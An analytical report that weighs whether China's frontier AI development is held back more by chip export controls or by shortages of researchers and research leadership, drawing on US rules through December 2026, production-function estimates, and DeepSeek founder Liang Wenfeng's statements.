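# Does China's frontier AI progress depend more on researchers or on computing power?

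## The question, the two inputs and the US controls

China has the second-largest group of advanced AI developers, after the United States. Its best models trail the best American ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips needed for such models. Analysts disagree about how much of the lag is due to limited access to chips. Some think Chinese developers have enough researchers but not enough hardware. Others think more hardware would help less, because the main shortage is of researchers. This could be a shortage of the many researchers needed to do advanced work, or of the few who can decide which work to do.

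### Compute and people

The frontier is the capability level of the strongest AI models at a given date. It rises over time, so a developer can improve its models every month without getting closer to the frontier.

Compute is the computing power available to a developer. It depends on how many chips the developer has, how good each chip is, and whether the network between them lets thousands work as one machine. Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip from 2022) that would have the same computing power. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. China's leading chip designer is Huawei, and its leading manufacturer is SMIC.

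Developers use compute for experiments, training runs and inference. In an experiment, researchers try out a change to a model's design, data or training method, usually at small scale, and most of the changes fail. The compute used for experiments is called research compute. A final training run then occupies a large cluster for weeks or months to produce one model. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, puts the growth in compute per frontier run at 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Inference means running the trained model to answer users, and it takes compute for as long as anyone uses the product.

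The three uses of chips overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones, so the chips spend much of their time on inference that serves no user. The distinction still matters because all three uses draw on the same stock of chips. A company whose chatbot suddenly becomes popular may have to take chips away from its own researchers.

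Talent depth is the number of researchers and engineers who can do frontier work under someone else's direction, such as keeping ten thousand chips in use, preparing data, and running experiments and interpreting the results correctly. Senior research leadership is the few experienced people who choose research directions, allocate compute and hold a team together. A country can train a huge number of engineers and still have very few people who have taken a frontier model from first experiment to release.

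### What "binding constraint" means

In a bakery with six bakers, one oven and trays of dough already waiting, a seventh baker would mostly lengthen the queue, while a second oven would nearly double the bread. The oven is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would speed progress most while the others stay fixed. The bakers still matter, because a better baker burns fewer loaves and gets more out of the same oven. How far skill can substitute for equipment in AI research is a large part of the dispute.

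Arguments about Chinese AI often run three questions together.

1. Which input limits China now? In the bakery, the oven.
2. Which input would limit China next, if the first shortage eased? Give the bakery five ovens and six bakers can no longer fill them.
3. Which input can US policy change? Suppose the landlord controls the electricity supply. The landlord can stop the bakery from adding ovens but has no say in who learns to bake.

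Proving that a Chinese laboratory is short of chips answers only the first of these questions. With more chips, the laboratory might catch up, or it might run short of research leadership a few months later. Chip controls would not be pointless even if leadership proved to be the scarcest input. The US government cannot ration research judgement inside China, but it can ration chips, and a tight enough ration could make chips the binding constraint even if they were not before.

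### The rival positions

McGuire says bluntly that the US lead rests on access to computing power, and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. On this view, more chips would lead fairly directly to better Chinese models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, takes the same position but measures computing power differently. It argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match US training runs.

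According to the talent-depth position, much frontier skill is practical, and people learn it mainly by working alongside others who already have it. On this view, China has many graduates but too few people with that experience, partly because some of the best have gone to work for American laboratories. Extra chips would therefore run well below their potential.

Those who stress senior leadership accept that China has many able engineers. They think it lacks people who can choose a research direction before anyone else has shown that it works, and commit scarce compute to it. If they are right, more chips and engineers would mostly help Chinese laboratories repeat American results sooner.

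### The Chinese developers

Seven companies recur in the evidence.

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became known worldwide in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models, many of which anyone can download.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.
- Tencent, the company behind WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models.
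- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup from 2023, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US suppliers may not serve without a licence.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai startup from 2021, makes language and video models.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have large profitable businesses and their own data centres. The startups have neither on that scale and rent much of their compute, so the same rule can affect companies on this list quite differently.

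### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. The chip ban covered only chips that reached both a limit on processing speed and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the data exchange and leaving the processing speed nearly unchanged. It sold about 790,000 of them, by CSIS's count.

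BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and set limits on total processing performance (operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers) and on performance relative to chip area. These limits covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under them. The H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, from which it derives, but it kept fast memory, which makes it much more useful for inference than for training.

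In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 itself to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. According to McGuire, the H200 has nine times the processing power that the control thresholds allow. The government collects the 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the importer pays the tariff when they enter the United States, before they go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which would explain the detour. In January 2026 BIS began to review H200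 applications case by case, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

### The rules in force in December 2026

A Chinese developer can seek compute by several routes, and the law treats each one differently.

| Route | US rule on 5 December 2026 | Position in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200 | Controlled; no approved sales to China | Sellers offer smuggled servers |
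| Buy H200s | Case-by-case licence and 25% tariff | Beijing admits small lots; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy weaker chips that fall under the limits | Legal | Large orders |
| Rent chips in data centres abroad | Licence needed above a size limit since 19 November 2026 | Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence |
| Have TSMC or another foreign plant make Chinese designs | Ban on advanced AI chips | TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Huawei chip dies in 2023 and 2024, by McGuire's account |
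| Make chips in China | US and allied limits on equipment; US limits on high-bandwidth memory since December 2024 | SMIC was still at the 7-nanometre generation in late 2025, again according to McGuire |

The rental rule is the newest, and it makes some earlier accounts of the controls out of date. In December 2025 McGuire could still say that Chinese companies were free to rent American chips through the cloud. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. An H200 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of them, or 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, which is tiny compared with a frontier training cluster.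 Data centres that work as a linked whole count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between them.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. It is not yet known how freely BIS will grant licences. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor declined to enforce.

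### Whether China lets its companies buy

Few H200 chips have reached mainland China, despite US approvals. In July 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Most of each company's US-approved allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

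By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. The Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes that figure to two unnamed people and adds that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. It also cites a July report in The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. Meanwhile ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the US rules.

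Then, on 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's sales of these chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. If a chip costs $25,000, which is a rough guess, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000. So if the count of 600,000 is right, most of those chips were either unsold or recorded as something other than sales to China.

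For the first of the three questions, Beijing's decision to turn away American chips is poor evidence that Chinese laboratories have enough of them. Reuters attributes the restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology, and describes companies that want the chips and cannot get enough. McGuire thought the earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to something better. That now looks less likely, because the United States did offer something better and Beijing held most of it at the border.

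Some chips reach China illegally. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

US law may soon tighten again. Huang defends licensed sales, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China any powerful chips. On the day Huang testified, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cleared three bills to join the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. None was law on 5 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The administration has not approved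 Blackwell sales, so the ban would mainly stop the president from allowing them later. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

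## How computing power and researchers combine in AI research

Chip rules do the most damage to a laboratory that has no other way to get the same research done. If more or better researchers can stand in for missing hardware, the damage is smaller. Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The usual one for this question is the constant-elasticity form:

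Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the laboratory's research output, K is its research compute, and L is the amount of work its researchers do. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to researchers. The exponent r, always below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other.

Since r is hard to interpret directly, economists convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by s%. When s is 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions. They are complements if s is below 1, meaning that a shortage of either holds back output, and substitutes if s is above 1. When s is 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

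### A laboratory with one-twentieth of the compute

Suppose a laboratory has as many researchers as its rival but one-twentieth of the compute. This ratio is only illustrative, and actual chip totals come later. The rival's compute, researchers and output each count as 1, and a is 0.5. If s is 0.5, then r is −1, so the output of the laboratory with less compute is 1/(0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.095.

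| Elasticity s | Output (rival = 1) | Gain from doubling compute | Gain from doubling researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 91% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 16% | 79% |

The laboratory is equally short of chips in every row, but chips are the binding constraint only in the first row. At s = 2, it would do much better to hire researchers than to add chips. So even a severe shortage of chips does not by itself prove that chips are the binding constraint.

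The laboratories in the table differ only in compute, so compute explains the whole gap between them at every elasticity. Yet at s = 2, the smaller one would improve fastest by adding people. Evidence that China lags because it has fewer chips therefore does not establish that a few more chips would help it most.

A low elasticity also limits how much adding researchers can help. At s = 0.5, an unlimited supply of researchers would raise the smaller laboratory's figure only from 0.095 to 0.1.

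### Attempts to measure the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate s for AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 on OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each, they estimated headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of compute. They assumed that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, and estimated how much the mix shifted as relative prices changed.

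They estimated s, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using two measures of research compute. When they measured it in units of calculation, s was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. When they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, dividing research compute by the compute that goes into training, s was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two inputs cannot replace each other at all.

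The results differ depending on how the price of computing is measured. Calculation became far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of spending, as happens when a firm can replace an expensive input with a cheap one. But training runs grew even faster than calculation got cheaper, so the price of one experiment at frontier scale rose faster than pay. By that measure, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

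The data are weak for research compute, the most important variable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same throughout. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this problem. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and their data cover only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, for only 2023 and 2024.

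Later figures make the ratio look doubtful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The press report probably divided training from research differently, but the gap between the two figures is large. Denain and Wu also used stock-market filings to put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu. So even laboratories that follow the frontier use most of their development compute for work other than the final training run, and counting only the chips needed for that run understates what they need.

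The latest survey of the evidence, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), does not settle the matter. It calls the findings of Whitfill and Wu, who are both among its co-authors, inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute and see what each team achieves. As a cheaper substitute, it suggests asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

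Research budgets provide rougher evidence. If s is 1 and a laboratory can buy whatever it wants at market prices, the weight a equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75%, with a central figure of 67%. With a at two-thirds, doubling compute raises output by 59% and doubling researchers raises it by 26%. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a DeepMind researcher on the Gemini team who guessed that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute, which implies a similar weight of 0.7.

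The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are guesses about rich American laboratories. The budget method is also likely to be inaccurate for China, because a company that cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price spends less on compute than it would like. Its budget therefore understates what extra chips would be worth to it.

The published estimates of s range from about 0 to 2.6, which covers every row of the table. The choice between them depends largely on whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full size.

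### Advances that pay off only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that tests on small models reliably predict results on large ones. If such tests were reliable, a laboratory with little compute could find nearly everything its rivals find. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements combined, including published estimates for methods they did not test, made training less than 100 times more efficient.

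Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the remainder comes from improvements that grow more valuable with scale. The biggest is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. They trained small models of several sizes using both the Transformer and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy error target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 compute levels gives even an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct. For tiny models, the total gain from a decade of algorithmic improvements may have been only about 20-fold.

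This is a long extrapolation because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than frontier models had in 2023. The study also covers only the period before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven advances by whether they need scale and reached a less pessimistic conclusion for laboratories short of chips. The largest gains came from advances that depend on scale: 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word. Improvements that help at any size mostly gave gains of less than twofold, but these add up. Three of them together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in a model of about 50 million parameters. The reduction was only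 1.8-fold in a model of about 110 million parameters, so even these improvements may depend somewhat on scale. By contrast, sparse attention, which lets a model skip most comparisons between distant words, was harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can slow progress but not stop it. Their leading example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. V3 uses mixture of experts, a technique listed as scale-dependent, so DeepSeek evidently had enough compute to benefit from it.

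An advance becomes useful at some absolute amount of compute, which a laboratory far behind the frontier can still have. If compute per frontier run grows 4.2-fold a year, as McGuire estimates, a developer with a twentieth of the frontier's training compute has as much as the frontier had about two years earlier, and can use whatever worked at that scale.

Finding the next such advance is harder. As Gundlach and colleagues note, an idea that matters enormously at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. A laboratory without the compute for a large test will tend to drop the idea, and its researchers will then seem to outsiders to lack vision. A shortage of compute could therefore explain some of what people attribute to weak research leadership in China. The reverse is also possible, because someone still has to decide to run the large test without knowing whether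 the idea will work.

How much damage this does depends on how much the value of better algorithms depends on scale. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic quality times training compute, so a laboratory with equally good algorithms and a twentieth of the compute has a twentieth of the capability. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which an algorithm's quality counts only up to the laboratory's amount of compute. If two laboratories both have algorithms of quality 20, but one has 1 unit of compute and the other has 20, the first reaches a capability of 1 × 1 = 1 and the second reaches 20 × 20 = 400. A 20-fold gap in compute therefore produces a 400-fold gap in capability, measured on the model's own scale and not by benchmark scores.

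Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to expect a milder effect. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they had plenty of compute. People who expect to stay short of compute have good reason to look for methods that need less, and academic laboratories already do this to some extent. If so, the elasticity is higher over a decade than over a year, and long-lasting chip controls would push Chinese researchers towards methods that make the controls less effective.

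### What the simple model leaves out

The formula treats compute (K) and research labor (L) as separate quantities. In practice, researchers learn by running experiments, so the compute they use now adds to their skill later. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has even claimed that the talent gap comes from the compute gap.

In the s = 2 row of the table, where compute seemed least important, doubling it added 16%. If the extra experiments also made the researchers 20% more effective after two years, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain would be 33%. Hiring would still add more, but by a much smaller margin. An estimate based on a single year of a laboratory's work would miss this effect, as would any estimate that treats headcount as a complete measure of L.

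The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, so one more person, even a research director, changes L by a fraction of a percent in a laboratory of several hundred. But a few people may decide how well the laboratory uses all of its compute. If half of its experiments test ideas that a more experienced director would have dismissed, replacing the director has the same effect as doubling compute. At s = 0.5, that increases output by 91%, while doubling the research staff increases it by 2%.

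People who stress chips and people who stress senior leadership disagree less than they seem to, because the scarcer compute is and the harder it is to replace, the more a laboratory gains from leaders who waste little of it. A low elasticity mainly weakens the talent-depth position, since adding staff without adding chips then achieves almost nothing. No estimate of s can test the leadership claim, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that all labour is alike. For a similar reason, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately.

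Finally, the formula describes a laboratory that works alone, but real laboratories copy one another. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examines whether copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Rediscovering a rival's method takes fewer resources than inventing it, but leaders can copy followers too, and a new training run still takes months. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

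One would then expect followers to skip much of the experimenting and put more of their compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu observe that MiniMax fits this expectation and Zhipu does not. Three companies are too few to conclude much more.

### When AI does the research

AI systems, which run on chips, now do part of the researchers' work. In Whitfill and Wu's version of the formula for this case, L is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers. The number of AI researchers is the compute set aside to run them divided by the compute each one needs. A laboratory can therefore increase L by using some of its compute, K, to run AI researchers.

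This greatly changes the worked example, in which a laboratory with one-twentieth of its rival's compute had 0.37 of its rival's output at s = 2 because its people made up for much of the shortage. If AI did nine-tenths of the rival's research work, and each laboratory had AI researchers in proportion to its compute, the smaller laboratory's output would fall to 0.12 of its rival's. If AI did practically all the work, that share would fall to 0.05 at any elasticity, since the smaller laboratory would have one-twentieth of both inputs. A large human workforce would no longer be much protection against chip controls. The example also assumes that both sides have equally good AI researchers, which overstates the relative output of whichever side has the weaker models.

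One objection is that automated AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case where the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is about 0.83 (r = −0.2). Even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally weighted inputs, the maximum speedup would be twofold. These limits cap what a leader can gain from automation, but they don't help a follower with fewer chips, which reaches its own ceiling at a lower level.

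A better argument that people will remain important is that AI cannot yet do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. More efficient AI does the automated tasks with fewer resources, while more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need humans. Until very few of those tasks remain, human researchers limit the pace of research as a whole. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it covers only how AI replaces researchers.

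According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but OpenAI is choosing to use compute as research labour.

The effect of AI tools on the pace of research is harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more value they created with AI tools. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the reported gains at 1.4- to 2-fold. Staff at Anthropic reported about 4-fold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They calculate that even if the Anthropic figure were accurate, each extra point on a combined index of AI benchmarks would have raised research productivity by about 9%. They roughly estimate that each point would have to raise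 productivity by 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute.

The most direct evidence, from November, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which rests on unusual access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

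If AI labour alone had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, an elasticity as low as s = 0.5 would be hard to believe. At that elasticity, with fixed compute and evenly balanced inputs, research output could approach double its old level only with an almost unlimited supply of extra labour. But the company's compute was very likely growing too, and AI may also have helped its staff get more out of each experiment. Outsiders cannot separate these effects, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

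A doubling at a compute-rich competitor is bad for Chinese laboratories whatever the elasticity. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-run research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and warned that they could widen the gap between laboratories even if the gap in compute did not change. METR's figure suggests that this has begun.

There is also evidence that compute can still buy only a limited amount of good research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. In work of this kind, a laboratory with good researchers and few chips can still find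 improvements that a richer rival could not get just by running more agents.

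## What Chinese lab leaders and researchers say

Nearly all leaders of Chinese AI labs say they are short of chips. Many think something else is missing too, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has made strong statements that support both the case for computing power and the case for researchers. Lab leaders know which experiments they cancelled and why, which economic estimates miss. But they also need to raise money and keep staff, which may influence what they say.

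### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

In July 2024, half a year before R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang gave an interview to a sub-brand of the Chinese business site 36Kr. Asked about fundraising, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*.

The rest of the interview, which later readers have drawn on less, is mostly about people. Liang said that Chinese companies had plenty of capital for innovation but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. Others put China one or two years behind the United States, but he thought "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and that China would stay a follower until this changed.

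He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to reach the same result. A factor of two came from weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two from getting less out of the data. If he was right, a Chinese laboratory with 10,000 chips could do only as much as a leading foreign one with 2,500. The skill gap made the chip ban hurt more, and better researchers could have recovered much of the loss without more chips. The estimate predates V3 and R1, which probably closed some of the gap.

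Liang's favourite example of originality is multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the part of a language model that relates words to each other. It uses 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design. The idea came from a young researcher who had been reading about how attention mechanisms evolved and wanted to try an alternative. Liang assigned a team, which took months to get it working. Another AI researcher told the interviewers that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the first meeting, for lack of confidence. The project needed spare chips in DeepSeek's training cluster, which anyone at the company could use without asking permission, but it also needed someone willing to commit a team to an unproven idea.

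The team behind that model, DeepSeek V2, included nobody who had returned from overseas. Liang described its members as recent graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. He conceded that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but said perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

### The leaked minutes of 2026

By 2026 Liang was blaming almost everything on a lack of computing power, according to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has never confirmed. He spoke to investors for about four hours in May, during the company's first outside funding round. The transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026).

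There is some reason to think the text is genuine, although Bloomberg could not verify it. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. He would have less reason to be frustrated if someone had made the meeting up, though a distorted account of a real meeting might also have frustrated him.

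The wording is less reliable than the gist. Parts of the Chinese text are garbled, and the English versions add errors. In the questions and answers published by Momentum Works (2026), a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, an investor asks about catching up with "the MILES/office level" of coding agent, probably a mishearing of Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models. The sums in yuan in 36Kr's English translation are ten times too large. The side-by-side text from Sinocism (2026), another newsletter, correctly says that DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang.

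In the fullest Chinese text, on the investor site Gelonghui, Liang says that talent is not the bottleneck and that resources are the biggest one. He guesses that slightly more than half of the smartest Chinese researchers go abroad and the rest stay. He says that who leaves is more or less random, so the two countries are drawing on the same pool of people, and that China also trains many more every year.

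He does accept that Chinese researchers as a group are now behind American ones. He attributes this to their having had less compute, so they have run fewer experiments and learned less. This learning effect is plausible, and the simple production function leaves it out. But if American researchers are better mainly because they have run more experiments, a Chinese company can acquire some of that experience by hiring someone who ran them at an American laboratory, which the export controls don't prevent.

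Liang believes the biggest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each word they process, against tens of billions in the biggest Chinese ones. American laboratories do not publish these figures, so this is an informed guess. He says that training alone would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, for a model of that size. At one point he says DeepSeek could not afford this even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan. At another he says a developer in China could manage such a run but could not do enough research beforehand to make it worthwhile. DeepSeek therefore stays at the smaller scale, where it still has many experiments to run. The second statement fits better with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs take only a minority of development compute.

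The best evidence of a chip shortage in the minutes is Liang's complaint that he cannot spend his money. He wants to spend all of it on Nvidia chips, even at a premium, and would be delighted to use it up in six months. But he doesn't expect to find enough chips at a reasonable price, and says DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well to spend even 20 billion yuan this year. By his figures, a server earns back its cost in ten months, so a company with money to spare would buy much more compute if it could. He also had little reason to invent this complaint for investors, since it might make them ask why he needs their money.

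Versions of the minutes differ on how far behind DeepSeek considers itself. In the version that the business newspaper Yicai saw, the lag is 12 to 18 months, and DeepSeek has about one-twentieth of the compute of the leading American companies, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek hopes to cut the lag to three to six months.

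At McGuire's growth rate, a company with a twentieth of the frontier's training compute would be about two years behind. Better methods published in the meantime should shorten that delay somewhat, so a lag of 12 to 18 months is about what we would expect. Compute could therefore explain DeepSeek's whole lag, even if its researchers are no weaker. But this estimate is too rough to exclude a researcher gap worth a few months in either direction, and the one-twentieth seems to refer to all of a company's compute, not just what it uses for training.

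### Where Liang's account points to people

In the same minutes, Liang tells the investors that DeepSeek's single core interest is keeping its team stable. He says that if nobody leaves, the company is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and that neither money nor resources are a problem. This appears to directly contradict his statement elsewhere in the talk that resources are the biggest bottleneck.

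Liang's two statements can both be true if they answer different questions. He calls resources the bottleneck when explaining why DeepSeek is behind the Americans now, and he talks about the team when considering what could make the company fail altogether. In his view, other setbacks would delay DeepSeek by a year or so at most, whereas losing the team could end the effort. He still considers chips the binding constraint. He fears losing the team he has, but he does not say that a bigger one would help much.

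Liang says that if DeepSeek's most important and longest-serving employees stay, the others are unlikely to leave, even with fewer stock options. This is close to the senior-leadership position. He denies that his people are cleverer than those at other Chinese companies, and credits DeepSeek's success to how it organises and motivates them. Many of those rivals have more chips than DeepSeek, so he evidently thinks something other than chips sets it apart within China, whatever explains the gap between China and the United States.

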